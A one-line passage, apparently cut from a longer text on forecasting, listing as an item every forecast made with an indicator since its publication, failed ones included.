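- every forecast made with the indicator since publication, including those that failed.
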